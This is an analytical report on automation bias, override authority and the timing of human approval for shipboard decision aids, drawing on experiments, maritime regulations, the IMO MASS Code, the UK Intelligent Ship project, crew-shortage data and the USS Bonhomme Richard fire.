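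A breakdown also differs from wrong advice because people usually know when the automation has stopped. When the life-support aid gave its wrong diagnosis, students with the most automated version followed it no more often than the others (36%, compared with 43% of those who received only a diagnosis and 50% of those who also received recommended actions). A navy that removes the final automatic step may preserve some manual skill without making its crews better at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

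### The grounding of Royal Majesty

All three mechanisms may have contributed when the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in June 1995. Soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its course and speed, and showed the change only in small letters on its display. The autopilot treated the estimate as a true position.

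The officers plotted the ship's position every hour but took each position from the same receiver. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate navigation system that could have revealed the error. As the ship approached the coast, one officer mistook a different buoy on the radar for the one he expected. Another reported passing the next buoy although he had not seen it. After about 34 hours, the ship struck a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was injured.

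The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, but also criticised the system's design and their training. Nobody knows what the same officers would have done without GPS, so the accident offers no comparison as an experiment would. However, it shows how a crew can make every hourly check and learn nothing from them.

### What mariners say about AI advice

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed mariners about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Most were comfortable with technology, and their trust in the assistant was moderate. Several worried about faulty sensors, overreliance and junior officers losing their judgement, and one wrote that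 the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself".

Participants generally said that the assistant did not change what they intended to do. This does not show that they would resist bad advice, because they saw only still pictures with correct advice, and most had already judged the situations correctly. The survey was also about the bridge, not the engine room. It is useful evidence of what mariners think, but it may not predict what they would do, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also gave sensible answers on a questionnaire.

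### Training with wrong advice

The remedy with the best experimental support is letting people see the aid fail. In the second life-support experiment, the aid gave half of the students one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it was wrong again later, 2 of these 44 students followed it (about 5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20%). The students who had seen the early failure still checked more thoroughly after their trust had largely recovered.

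But practice with one kind of failure did not prepare people for the other. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, practice with unannounced faults did not help students reject a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of them followed it. In an earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully, but it did not make them watch the plant more closely when the aid gave no warning. Damage control training should therefore include cases where the aid misses a flood and cases where it reports one in the wrong compartment.

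Explaining the danger of automation bias helps less. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Training about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with the experiments showing that training can reduce it, at least for a few hours. The experimenters did not retest anyone months later.

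### Showing the plant before the recommendation

A display can show the state of the machinery before recommending an action, or without recommending one. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When either aid gave wrong information, pilots performed worse than they did without an aid, and they performed worst with the aid that also recommended an action.

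This supports showing the facts first when there is time to think, though decisions may be somewhat slower. Students with the most automated life-support aid settled on the correct repair in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 for the others. Those seven seconds might matter in a fire, but not when a bearing has 15 weeks left.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports experiments in which a decision aid could reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. To follow this order, an engineer could enter a provisional diagnosis before the software shows its own.

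Explanations are a weaker remedy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, so explainable systems do not prevent it. The most useful explanation identifies something the engineer can check, such as a cooling water temperature 12 degrees above normal for the present load. Zhang and colleagues argue that greater transparency helps operators of autonomous ships adjust their trust, but Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite having only modest trust in it.

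Their behaviour also suggests that a single figure for an aid's overall reliability would help little. A separate confidence figure for each recommendation could be more useful because it would show where to spend time checking. Suppose five of 100 recommendations are wrong, and four of those five are among the 10 marked low confidence. Checking those 10 would catch most of the errors with a tenth of the work. But the figures must be calibrated, so that about 90% of the recommendations marked "90%" turn out to be right. They will also fail if a stuck sensor causes the software to give a wrong recommendation high confidence. The life-support experiments did not test stated confidence, so this idea needs a trial.

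### Making someone check

A company can require independent evidence before anyone acts on a recommendation. For example, it could have the engineer write down the local gauge reading before seeing the software's prediction. This would be better than only requiring the engineer to open a screen, which is not enough, since the 11 students who opened everything still made the error.

The recall test offers some indirect support for this. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis in the second experiment could not recall all the readings they had checked. An engineer has to notice a value to write it down, and most of those who checked fully but still made the error had not noticed what they checked. The form should also give the acceptable range, which Viking Sky's engineers lacked when they measured their oil.

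Adding a second person helps less than people might expect. In the study by Skitka and colleagues, pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. The second student in each pair had to solve arithmetic problems while watching the displays, much as a second engineer would have other work to do. On a ship, it would probably be better to send the second engineer to check the machine than to have both engineers watch the same screen.

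Evidence that accountability improves checking is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. A standing order that makes the engineer responsible for every decision may assign blame without improving how well the engineer checks the AI's recommendations.

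### Refusing good advice

People also reject advice that is right. In the second life-support experiment, a single wrong diagnosis sharply reduced trust, and it took about 20 correct ones to restore it. The loss of trust made the students check more, which was useful because checking was quick. An engineer who has walked to several machines and found nothing wrong may stop going, just as crews silence nuisance alarms.

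In the time-pressure experiments, people working with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. This is a poor result for human oversight, but it comes from a laboratory task in which people could not gather evidence that the aid lacked, whereas a ship's engineer can sometimes go and look at the equipment.

Distrust of one function may not spread to the others. Bahner and colleagues found that students who had learned to doubt the aid's alarms still treated its diagnoses as before, but an earlier study by Muir and Moray found that distrust did spread. If a ship's vibration model has a poor record, its owner should find out whether the crew has also stopped trusting the fire detection.

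Training that includes wrong advice could make trainees more likely to reject good advice if instructors reward every refusal. They should mix in good advice that looks surprising and count how often trainees reject it.

### Whether researchers find too much bias

Some of the evidence may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* notes that five of the studies that found this bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. Some participants who appeared biased may therefore have had no reason to check the advice.

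Relying on silence can also be reasonable. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault in the next hour and the alarm system announces 94% of faults. If no alarm sounds, the chance that there was a fault is only about

1% × 6% = 0.06%

An engineer who watches a machine less because it has an alarm, and spends more time watching another, is using the alarm as its designers intended. To call this complacency, a researcher needs to show that the engineer checked the machine less often than the risk justified.

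This criticism is a good reason not to apply the students' error rates directly to ships. The problem remains, though, because the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts doing a familiar job. Marine engineers have a strong reason to check advice because they are aboard the ship. They may check most carefully when they know the machine well and can easily reach it, and be more likely to accept the advice when they have just woken up and the machine is several decks below.

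## Who may approve, refuse or override when time is short

An engineer who doubts a recommendation needs the authority to refuse it and enough time to do so. The authority is usually clear, because maritime law and naval regulations give one person the final decision and let that person delegate parts of it. Time is harder to provide, since an emergency can be as short as the Dali accident, which took roughly four minutes in all.

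### The master's final say

IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2018), which became mandatory in 1998, requires the company operating a ship to document the authority of everyone whose work affects safety. The company must also state that the master has overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution, and to ask the company for help.

shipinspection.eu's *SOLAS regulation V/34.1* quotes a related rule, which forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else to stop the master from taking a decision that the master considers necessary for safety at sea. The Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions' *Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* put an earlier version into British law without reducing the powers of pilots and harbour masters.

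Neither international rule mentions software. The rules don't apply to a program, because it is not a person, but they do cover the company that installs it. An owner who set up an optimiser so that nobody aboard could stop it from cutting engine power might well be restricting the master's decisions.

A master may still hesitate to use this authority against software, because the refusal is recorded and the company paid for the system. If the company reviews only the refusals that turn out badly, masters will soon learn to accept the software's advice.

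### What the engineer on watch may decide

The master and the chief engineer may both be asleep when a recommendation appears. The engineer on watch must call the chief engineer when in doubt, but must also act immediately if safety requires it. This leaves much to the engineer's judgement, though the chief engineer's standing orders can make these duties more specific.

*Taking over the watch* quotes the international watchkeeping rules, which require a relieving engineer to know these orders before the watch begins. The orders are therefore a good place to list the recommendations the engineer may accept alone. For example, the chief engineer might let the watch start a standby generator at any time, but require a call to the bridge before anyone stops a generator while the ship is in a channel.

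The orders should also cover refusals. An engineer who rejects advice to stop a hot generator has decided to keep it running, and may need the chief engineer's agreement as much as one who accepts the advice.

### Naval command and immediate actions

The rule on the master's discretion is in SOLAS chapter V, which exempts naval vessels but encourages them to comply as closely as possible, according to *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 Navigation*, guidance from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency. A warship's captain gets authority from military command instead. Under U.S. Navy Regulations, the commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute". The officer may delegate authority but remains responsible for the result.

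Navies delegate many urgent decisions in advance through written casualty procedures. The US Navy's procedures for engineering casualties include immediate actions, which watchstanders memorize and carry out without waiting for an order. If a pump fails, the watchstander starts the standby pump and then reports it. The commanding officer in effect approved the action months earlier, when there was time to consider it.

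The right action can depend on where the ship is. Before a US warship enters a narrow channel, its captain can order a restricted manoeuvring doctrine, which changes some procedures to put propulsion and steering ahead of protecting the machinery. This is a useful model for decision aids, since a crew could approve one set of automatic actions for the open sea and another for confined waters, and switch between them before the danger begins.

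### IMO's new code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). It does not apply to warships.

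It is not entirely clear whether the Code covers a crewed ship with a decision aid. Its preamble states that enhanced automation does not by itself make a ship autonomous. But the Code defines equipment as "autonomous" if it can determine control actions without human intervention, and its definition of control actions includes analysing information, so a diagnostic program could arguably qualify. The ship's flag state decides whether the other rules are sufficient for a particular ship.

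The Code requires every ship it covers to have a human master with the means to intervene in every mode of operation. The master may be ashore if nobody is aboard, but must be on the ship if there are any crew or passengers. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time.

The crew or remote operators must be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They must also have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. The Code does not specify a length of time, so what counts as "ample" will depend on what the designer and the flag state agree.

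For navigation, the override must be simple to use, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. The chapter on machinery and electrical power has no matching rule, although the general requirements for human control still apply. This is a weakness, because a crew may need to override a generator's automation just as quickly.

The fire chapter is stronger. It calls for independent means of detecting and confirming a fire, so a false reading from one heat sensor should not be enough to confirm one. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm must sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. The system must also show what the fire protection equipment has done and whether it has a fault. That would have helped the crew on ex-Shadwell, who had no indication that the water mist had failed.

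The Code leaves some questions for later. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that the committee saw no need yet for separate rules on delegating the master's tasks. It postponed a Saudi proposal on interaction between people and automation to a trial period, the experience-building phase, and planned to work out in December 2026 how that phase would run. The committee aims to adopt a mandatory code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

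### What classification societies check

Most of the detailed requirements for a ship's software come from classification societies. The MASS Code refers designers to requirement E22 of the International Association of Classification Societies, which sorts computer systems into three categories by the consequences of failure. The lowest is for systems whose failure would not be dangerous, such as those that only provide information. The highest is for systems whose failure could be immediately dangerous, such as propulsion and steering controls. Systems in higher categories need more testing and more scrutiny by the classification society.

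If an engineer has ten seconds to approve a decision aid's advice and almost always does, a wrong recommendation will have nearly the same effect as a wrong command. It would therefore be safer for a classification society to categorize the aid by what would happen if the crew followed its worst plausible advice than to treat it as an information system because it cannot move a valve.

For navigation, the classification society DNV's 2018 guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships distinguishes between software that supports a decision, software that acts after a person agrees, software that acts unless a person overrides it, and software that normally acts with no chance for a person to intervene.

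Remote control has older and firmer rules. Under SOLAS, only one station at a time may control a ship's propulsion, each station must show which one has control, and engineers must still be able to run the machinery locally if the remote system fails. Classification societies apply similar rules when they approve a ship's controls. These rules prevent the bridge and the engine control room from giving an engine conflicting orders. They do not cover cases where two programs give an engineer different advice.

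### Four ways to share a decision

The simplest arrangement is advice only, in which the system recommends an action and a person carries it out. In approval mode, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the system carries out the action after a person agrees. In veto mode, level 6, the system acts unless a person stops it in time. At level 7, the system acts automatically and reports afterward.

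| Arrangement | What the person must know | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The evidence for the advice and how to carry it out | Nothing happens |
| Approval mode | Everything the system will do after approval, and the latest useful moment to approve | Nothing happens, and the fault or fire continues |
| Veto mode | That a countdown is running, how to stop it, and what the ship loses either way | The action goes ahead |
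| Automatic action with a later report | What the system did, whether it worked, and how to undo it | The action has already happened, but side effects may go unnoticed |

If no one responds, the system takes no action in approval mode but goes ahead in veto mode, so a crew member who confuses the two may cause what they meant to prevent. The screen should show in words what will happen without a response, such as "Mist will start in 20 seconds" or "Mist will not start without approval."

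Some systems ask for approval but act anyway if nobody replies within, say, 30 seconds. This is veto mode, whatever the maker calls it. It may be sensible for an unattended machinery space, where the engineer could be several decks away, but the crew should know that the system can act without their approval.

Actions the software takes automatically also need oversight. The report made afterward should cover side effects, such as hoses left without water when the software isolates a broken fire main, and include a measurement showing that the action worked.

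Zhang and colleagues' review of autonomous ships distinguishes between a backup operator, who watches and decides whether to take over, and a standby operator, who waits until the system requests help. The standby operator must first find out what is happening. The review also finds that unsafe human control actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, when a late request would leave that operator the least time to assess the situation.

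### A time budget for two emergencies

A crew can estimate in advance whether a person will have time to make a real decision:

time left for checking = time available − (notice + understand + decide + act)

The time available runs from the first alert to the moment when action would come too late, where "action" includes the time the equipment needs to take effect.

Take a slow machinery fault, with invented numbers. A generator's bearing is at 70°C and getting hotter by half a degree a minute, and the generator will shut down at 100°C:

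(100 − 70) ÷ 0.5 = 60 minutes

The software recommends starting another generator, moving the load to it and stopping the hot one. For comparison, suppose that burning fuel in another engine room will damage the steering cables above it in 120 seconds, and the software recommends shutting off the fuel and starting the water mist.

| Step | Hot bearing | Fuel fire |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 60 minutes | 120 seconds |
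| Notice the alert | 2 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Understand the advice | 8 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Decide | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Act | 15 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Left for checking | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |

Approval mode works well here because the engineer can walk to the generator, measure the bearing temperature with a separate thermometer and walk back in 12 minutes, which leaves 18 to spare. Even if the alert comes at night and the engineer needs another 10 minutes to wake up and reach the control room, 8 minutes remain.

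In the fire, checking the camera takes 20 seconds and leaves 10 seconds, which is enough if everything goes smoothly. Sending someone to look would take three minutes, so the camera is the only independent check available. If smoke hides the picture, the engineer has no useful check.

The budget is also very sensitive to distraction. Suppose the engineer is dealing with other alarms and notices the fire alert after 40 seconds instead of 10:

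120 − (40 + 30 + 20 + 30) = 0 seconds

Approval becomes a formality when the time left is shorter than the quickest check that could change the person's mind. At that point, the engineer can still press the button in time but can't look at the camera first, so requiring approval delays the mist without making the engineer any more likely to catch a mistake.

Several approval requests at once make the shortage of time worse. If the software requests approval separately for the fuel valves, the ventilation, the mist, the fire pump, the electrical supply and the fire doors, and each answer takes 20 seconds, the six answers take the full two minutes. A single request for the whole plan is faster, but the engineer may agree with five of the steps and object to the sixth because a person is still behind one of the fire doors. The display should let the engineer remove one step and approve the rest.

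Designers should measure these times with real crews, preferably at night and during an alarm flood, and use the slow results as well as the average. If a crew notices half its alerts in 10 seconds and half in 70, the average is 40 seconds, but the crew would start the mist 30 seconds too late in half the emergencies.

### The UK's Intelligent Ship project

One answer is to change how much the software may do as the situation changes. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (command and control), by Tate and Cooke (2024), describes how Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory explored this in its Intelligent Ship project. The project aimed to improve decisions rather than reduce the crew. It connected several AI programs, called agents, in a simulated warship and had them work with human operators.

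The agents included a navigation program; Rolls-Royce's Automated Chief Engineer, which controlled power and machinery; and the Internal Battle Intelligent System, which worked out ways to limit damage and recover from it. In the project's second phase, military advisers acted as operators in a naval scenario, and researchers assessed their trust, their situational awareness and how usable they found the system. In the third phase, researchers designed a team of people and agents for defence against air attack.

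The designers sorted decisions into three broad groups by complexity, risk and available time. The software would support a person's decision in the first group, share the work in the second, and act fully automatically in the third. The designers then looked for "hot spots", moments in an air attack when the crew would have to decide unusually fast or deal with unusual complexity.

An operator might also take more manual control in peacetime, to keep in practice and to learn the software's limits. Tate and Cooke compare this with driver assistance in cars, where drivers need to know what they are responsible for at any moment. They call for a clear policy on how and when the level of automation changes.

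A change in the level of automation can cause an accident if it surprises someone. If the software switches from approval mode to automatic action because it has detected a missile, an engineer about to refuse a generator shutdown may find that it has already happened. It would be safer for the captain to order the switch for a whole set of actions, as with the restricted manoeuvring doctrine, and for every control station to show the current mode.

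In the trials, operators also sometimes could not tell whether an agent had no recommendation or was still calculating one, which affected their trust and situational awareness. In the fuel fire, an engineer who waited 30 seconds for a recommendation that never came would use up all the time left for checking.

A simple remedy is for the display to show whether the agent is working, has finished or has failed to find an answer, and the time after which the crew should go ahead without it. The MASS Code requires software to provide "timely indicators of task status", which could cover this on ships subject to the Code.

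The project is better evidence about design problems than about performance. Tate and Cooke acknowledge that the experiments did not use realistic data, so the results show little about how the team would cope with noisy or missing sensor readings. The second-phase evaluation was qualitative, so it does not show how often the operators made better decisions with the agents than without them.

### When two programs disagree

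Each agent on a ship may give advice that is reasonable for its own purpose but conflicts with another agent's advice. In the Intelligent Ship project, the safest course for avoiding a collision might differ from the course that gave a weapon a clear line of sight, and the available power limited both.

The project used software to settle such conflicts, a process it called arbitration. The company Decision Lab developed the first arbitrator, which used reinforcement learning. For the third phase, the team also considered fixed rules, optimisation and Bayesian methods, which combine earlier beliefs with new data. It compared the methods on speed, ability to handle complex decisions and how well a person could understand the result. It proposed several layers of arbitrators, with one at the top to manage the others.

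An arbitrator needs to know how much each possible loss matters. Take an invented ship in a channel with an overheating generator. The machinery agent recommends stopping it, and the navigation agent recommends keeping it running. If it keeps running, there is a 20% chance of wrecking the generator. If it stops, there is a 2% chance that the ship will run aground for lack of power. The two choices have the same average loss when

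0.20 × loss of the generator = 0.02 × loss from a grounding

Keeping the generator running is justified if a grounding would be at least ten times as bad as losing the generator, and nearly any master would consider it much worse than that. But an arbitrator that learned its priorities from repair costs in ordinary service might give groundings too little weight because they are rare. The master or captain should therefore approve the priorities in advance, much as an officer on ex-Shadwell could choose between saving the ship and keeping it able to fight.

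SOLAS already has a rule for conflicts between safety and security. shipinspection.eu's *What does SOLAS say about resolving conflicts between ship safety and security* quotes it: safety comes first if, in the master's professional judgement, the two conflict. If a security system recommends keeping a door locked and a fire aid recommends opening it to let people escape, the arbitrator has a legal basis for following the fire aid. Most conflicts between machinery and navigation have no such rule.

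Arbitration can also hide useful information. If two agents disagree because one of them has a faulty sensor, showing only a single recommendation removes the best clue to the fault. The display should show that the agents disagreed and which measurement caused it. Agreement can also mislead, because two agents that use the same temperature reading will both be wrong if that reading is wrong.

### The case for deciding in advance

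The strongest reason to let software act immediately is that a rushed person may add little. The benefit of waiting for consent is

chance the advice is wrong × chance the person catches it × harm avoided

and the cost is

chance the advice is right × harm from the delay

Suppose an aid that starts water mist is wrong 10% of the time and a person looking at a camera catches half of its errors. A needless spray causes 20 hours of drying and repairs. When the fire is real, the delay adds 4 hours of repairs:

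benefit of waiting: 0.10 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 hour

cost of waiting: 0.90 × 4 = 3.6 hours

The crew should let the mist start automatically because, with these figures, waiting would be worthwhile only if the aid were wrong more than about 29% of the time.

People still make the decision when they approve an automatic action in advance. The chief engineer and master can work through the options in port, ask the manufacturer about side effects and try the action in a drill. They will probably make a better choice than an engineer who has just woken up. The ISM Code already requires companies to prepare procedures for possible emergencies and to hold drills, so a list of approved automatic actions would fit into existing practice.

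This works best for actions that are both urgent and easy to reverse, such as starting a standby generator, which the crew can stop again. But an action is reversible only if the crew can undo it before the ship needs what it has lost. Stopping the main engine may be reversible in mid-ocean, where a ten-minute restart does little harm, but not when the ship is three minutes from the rocks.

### The case for asking first

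The same calculation can favour waiting. Suppose an aid recommends stopping the main engine in a channel. It is again wrong 10% of the time and the person again catches half of the errors, but a needless stop now causes damage equivalent to 5,000 hours of work. Waiting a minute when the advice is right adds 50 hours of engine repairs:

benefit of waiting: 0.10 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 250 hours

cost of waiting: 0.90 × 50 = 45 hours

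Here the human check is well worth the delay, even though it misses half of the errors.

Some harms, such as a crew member's death, should not be weighed against working hours. Carbon dioxide can put out an engine room fire by displacing the oxygen, but this will also kill anyone left inside. Crews therefore count everyone before they release it, and IMO's fire safety rules generally do not allow automatic release. Software may be able to confirm the fire, but it cannot use a heat sensor to confirm that the room is empty.

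A person may also have information that the software lacks, such as that a welder is working in the compartment, that someone has just moved a sensor, or that the bridge is about to need full power. Automatic actions can have side effects. For example, firefighting water can reduce a ship's stability, and the MASS Code calls for stability monitoring during firefighting.

The right to refuse is useful only if the crew can run the equipment some other way. Tate and Cooke warn that future warships may be too complex, or have too few people aboard, for manual control after a failure. On such a ship, an override button might stop the software but leave the crew unable to do the software's job.

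The two cases lead to different answers for different actions, and sometimes for the same action in different waters. A ship's list might look like this:

| Action | Open sea | Narrow channel |
|---|---|---|
| Start a standby generator | Automatic, with a report | Automatic, with a report |
| Start water mist next to a detected fire | Automatic, with a report | Automatic, with a report |
| Reduce engine power because of a hot bearing | Veto mode, 60 seconds | Approval by the bridge |
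| Stop an apparently healthy generator to save fuel | Approval by the engineer on watch | Not allowed |
| Release carbon dioxide | Approval after counting the crew | Approval after counting the crew |

Each entry should also name who can withdraw the permission. The crew should review the list after any change to the equipment, since an automatic action that was safe with three working generators may not be safe with two.

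### Who answers for the outcome

Under the MASS Code, the master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, including when software is in control. The organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software are also expected to be accountable for how it performs, but the Code doesn't explain how a court should divide blame between them and the master. During the committee's discussions, one country raised the possibility of strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy, meaning that someone would have to pay for an accident even without proof of fault.

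Requiring human approval can shift blame onto a person without giving them any real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. If an engineer has five seconds to approve a plan, the log will list the engineer as having authorised it, even though the company and the designer had months to notice that five seconds was too short.

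It would be fairer to hold people responsible for the decisions they had time to make. The master and chief engineer would answer for the list of automatic actions they approved, the company for training and equipment, and the manufacturer for software that did not behave as described. An engineer would answer for approving or refusing advice they had time to check. This may be harder to apply under naval law, since a commanding officer remains responsible for decisions they delegate.

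Investigators would need good records to apply this. The MASS Code requires ships to keep data for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. The log should also show when each request appeared on the screen, what evidence was available and how long the person had to answer. If the time was too short for a useful check, investigators should look first at whoever designed or accepted the approval step.

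## Whether smaller crews keep the skill to take over

A crew that overrides its software has to do the job itself, and automation removes most of the chances to practise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in factories and power plants. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

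An invented ship shows how quickly practice disappears. Its engineers connect a generator by hand twice a day, or 730 times a year, and six of them share the work:

730 ÷ 6 = about 122 times a year each

The owner then installs a system that does this automatically but fails twice a year:

2 ÷ 6 = once every three years each

Experienced operators adjust a plant smoothly with few actions, while beginners overshoot and then correct. Bainbridge warned that these physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched screens for years may perform like a beginner. People also remember little of what they learn in a classroom if they never apply it. The first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. IMO issued its recommendation on unattended machinery spaces in 1971, so few engineers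 now at sea can have started work before ships had them.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer woken at night by an alarm, with five minutes to act, has no time to do this.

According to Bainbridge, people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in doing so.

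### Hands, knowledge and practice

A smaller crew may have too few people to hold hoses, carry pumps and relieve those who are exhausted. It may know too little about its own ship, such as which valve sticks or where the foam controls are. It may also lack practice in degraded modes, which means operating with some of the equipment or automation out of action.

A crew can have enough people, knowledge of the ship, or practice and still lack one of the others. Viking Sky had engineers who knew the plant, but they had never practised recovering from a blackout without a standby generator. A skilled engineer who joined yesterday may not know where the equipment is. A navy can fix a shortage of people by adding more, but learning the ship takes time aboard, and practice requires drills.

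Designs for small crews mostly address the shortage of people. Automatic valves and water mist helped the US Navy argue for cutting a destroyer's damage control organisation from 105 people to 45, and helped the Dutch navy argue for running a patrol vessel with 50. Neither figure shows how well the remaining crew would know the ship after several years of relying on this equipment.

### What happened when the US Navy cut its crews

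The US Navy reduced the size of its ships' crews in the early 2000s. In 2017 GAO reported that the Navy had not supported these cuts with adequate analysis, that the cuts might be creating safety risks, and that the Navy had reversed some of them. It also found that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, including some for seamanship. That was more than five times the proportion two years earlier. GAO later concluded that crew shortages had contributed to the Navy's fatal collisions in 2017.

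The shortages continued. By the Navy's own accounting, they grew from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020, according to Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021). GAO objected that the Navy had been comparing its crews with the number of positions it could afford, which hid part of the gap. SOFX's *Navy faces critical sailor shortages hindering ship maintenance and readiness* gives GAO's figures for late 2023, when the Navy's ships and submarines had 70,705 enlisted sailors and needed 84,379:

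(84,379 − 70,705) ÷ 84,379 = about 16%

The 15% and 16% may not use the same baseline, so they don't establish a trend.

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) surveyed the executive officers (second in command) of 232 ships, and 91% replied. Of those who completed the survey, 63% said it was moderately to extremely difficult to finish repairs under way with the sailors they had. 75% reported the same difficulty with repairs, and 64% with maintenance, when sailors had only their classroom training to rely on. These are opinions, but they come from nearly the whole active fleet, and they suggest that the shortage of skill is at least as serious as the shortage of sailors.

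The two shortages can make each other worse when overworked sailors leave and take their knowledge of the ship with them. One sailor told GAO that capable people burn out doing other people's maintenance and leave for better jobs, according to Navy Times' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* (2024).

In March 2026, GAO told the Senate that the Navy had acted on only one of that study's seven recommendations. The backlog of maintenance that sailors do themselves had fallen on carriers and surface ships but risen on submarines. The backlog of the most serious jobs, those that limit a ship's missions, grew by about 8% in fiscal year 2023. Seapower Magazine's *GAO* (2026) reports that attack submarines lost more than 15,000 operational days in a decade, partly because of maintenance delays, though this figure doesn't measure crews' skill.

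All of this evidence is about understaffing, and it does not show that automation caused the shortages. It is still relevant to automation because a navy that replaces sailors with equipment needs enough sailors to maintain the sensors, valves and pumps.

### The fire aboard USS Bonhomme Richard

The loss of the amphibious assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard to fire shows that installed equipment is of little use to a crew unfamiliar with it. The ship had more than 1,000 sailors, with 115 on duty the morning of the fire, and no software was advising them. The fire is therefore evidence about skill and upkeep, and only indirectly about automation.

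The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021) describes the fire of 12 July 2020, which started in the lower vehicle storage area when the ship was 19 months into a maintenance period in San Diego. Federal investigators classified the fire as arson, but the Navy attributed the loss of the ship to the failure to put the fire out.

| Time | Event |
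|---|---|
| Soon after 08:00 | A sailor sees what looks like fog in the lower vehicle area, smells no smoke and carries on |
| 08:20 | The officer on watch at the ship's entrance announces the emergency |
| 08:29 | The first firefighters from the naval base arrive |
| About 09:15 | The duty officer orders everyone without breathing apparatus off the ship |
| 09:44 | Someone opens the breakers for the after part of the ship, which stops the only working fire pumps |
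| About 09:50 | City firefighters spray secondary fires on the deck above, the first time anyone has attacked any of the flames |
| 10:50 | An explosion shakes the ship, minutes after the last firefighters leave |

At least ten minutes passed between the first sign of smoke and the announcement, partly because people wanted to confirm there was a fire. The supervisor in the damage control centre said both fire alarms for the lower vehicle area had gone off before the announcement. But the officer at the entrance thought the smoke might be harmless, perhaps from a diesel generator starting, and other sailors said they had learned to see a fire before reporting it. The alarms were right, and the crew could have announced the fire while someone went to look.

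About 87% of the ship's fire stations were in an inactive maintenance status. The Maritime Executive's *Crew's Unpreparedness Led to Loss of $1.2B U.S. Navy Amphib* puts the number working at 29 of 216. One team looking for a hose found none at the first station. At the second, one hose was in use over the ship's side and another was missing its end fitting, which had been cut off. The team went back without trying a foam hose reel on the same deck.

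The crew had also failed to get water or foam onto the fire within the required time in 14 consecutive drills. Most of the duty sailors did not know how to set fire boundaries or use the quick-disconnects, fittings that separate temporary cables and hoses so doors can close. The crew had received some training on these fittings early in the maintenance period but had never repeated it.

When the base firefighters arrived, many sailors assumed the firefighters had taken charge, and the crew sent no more of its own hose teams towards the fire. The firefighters did not know the ship and hauled their hoses up to the hangar, although a door near the pier was closer to the fire. Their fittings did not match the ship's, and their radios could not reach the city firefighters, though dispatchers could have linked the two systems.

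The fire burned until 16 July and damaged the ship beyond economical repair. The crew had enough people for a first attack on the fire. Sailors without full protective clothing entered the lower vehicle area more than 20 minutes after the first smoke, and the investigators concluded that a properly equipped hose team could have fought the fire there.

### The foam button

Nobody turned on the ship's foam sprinklers, which could have covered part of the lower vehicle area. A button on the deck above would have started the sprinklers on the port side of that area. The investigators found that sailors could have reached the button until at least 10:00, but nobody they interviewed had considered pushing it or showed any knowledge of where it was or what it did.

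The investigators could not determine whether the foam system's button worked, because the crew had done the April maintenance checks improperly. The investigation suggests that pushing it at any time before the explosion could have helped, but the foam needed the fire pumps, which lost power at 09:44. That still gave the crew plenty of time to push it, 84 minutes from the announcement.

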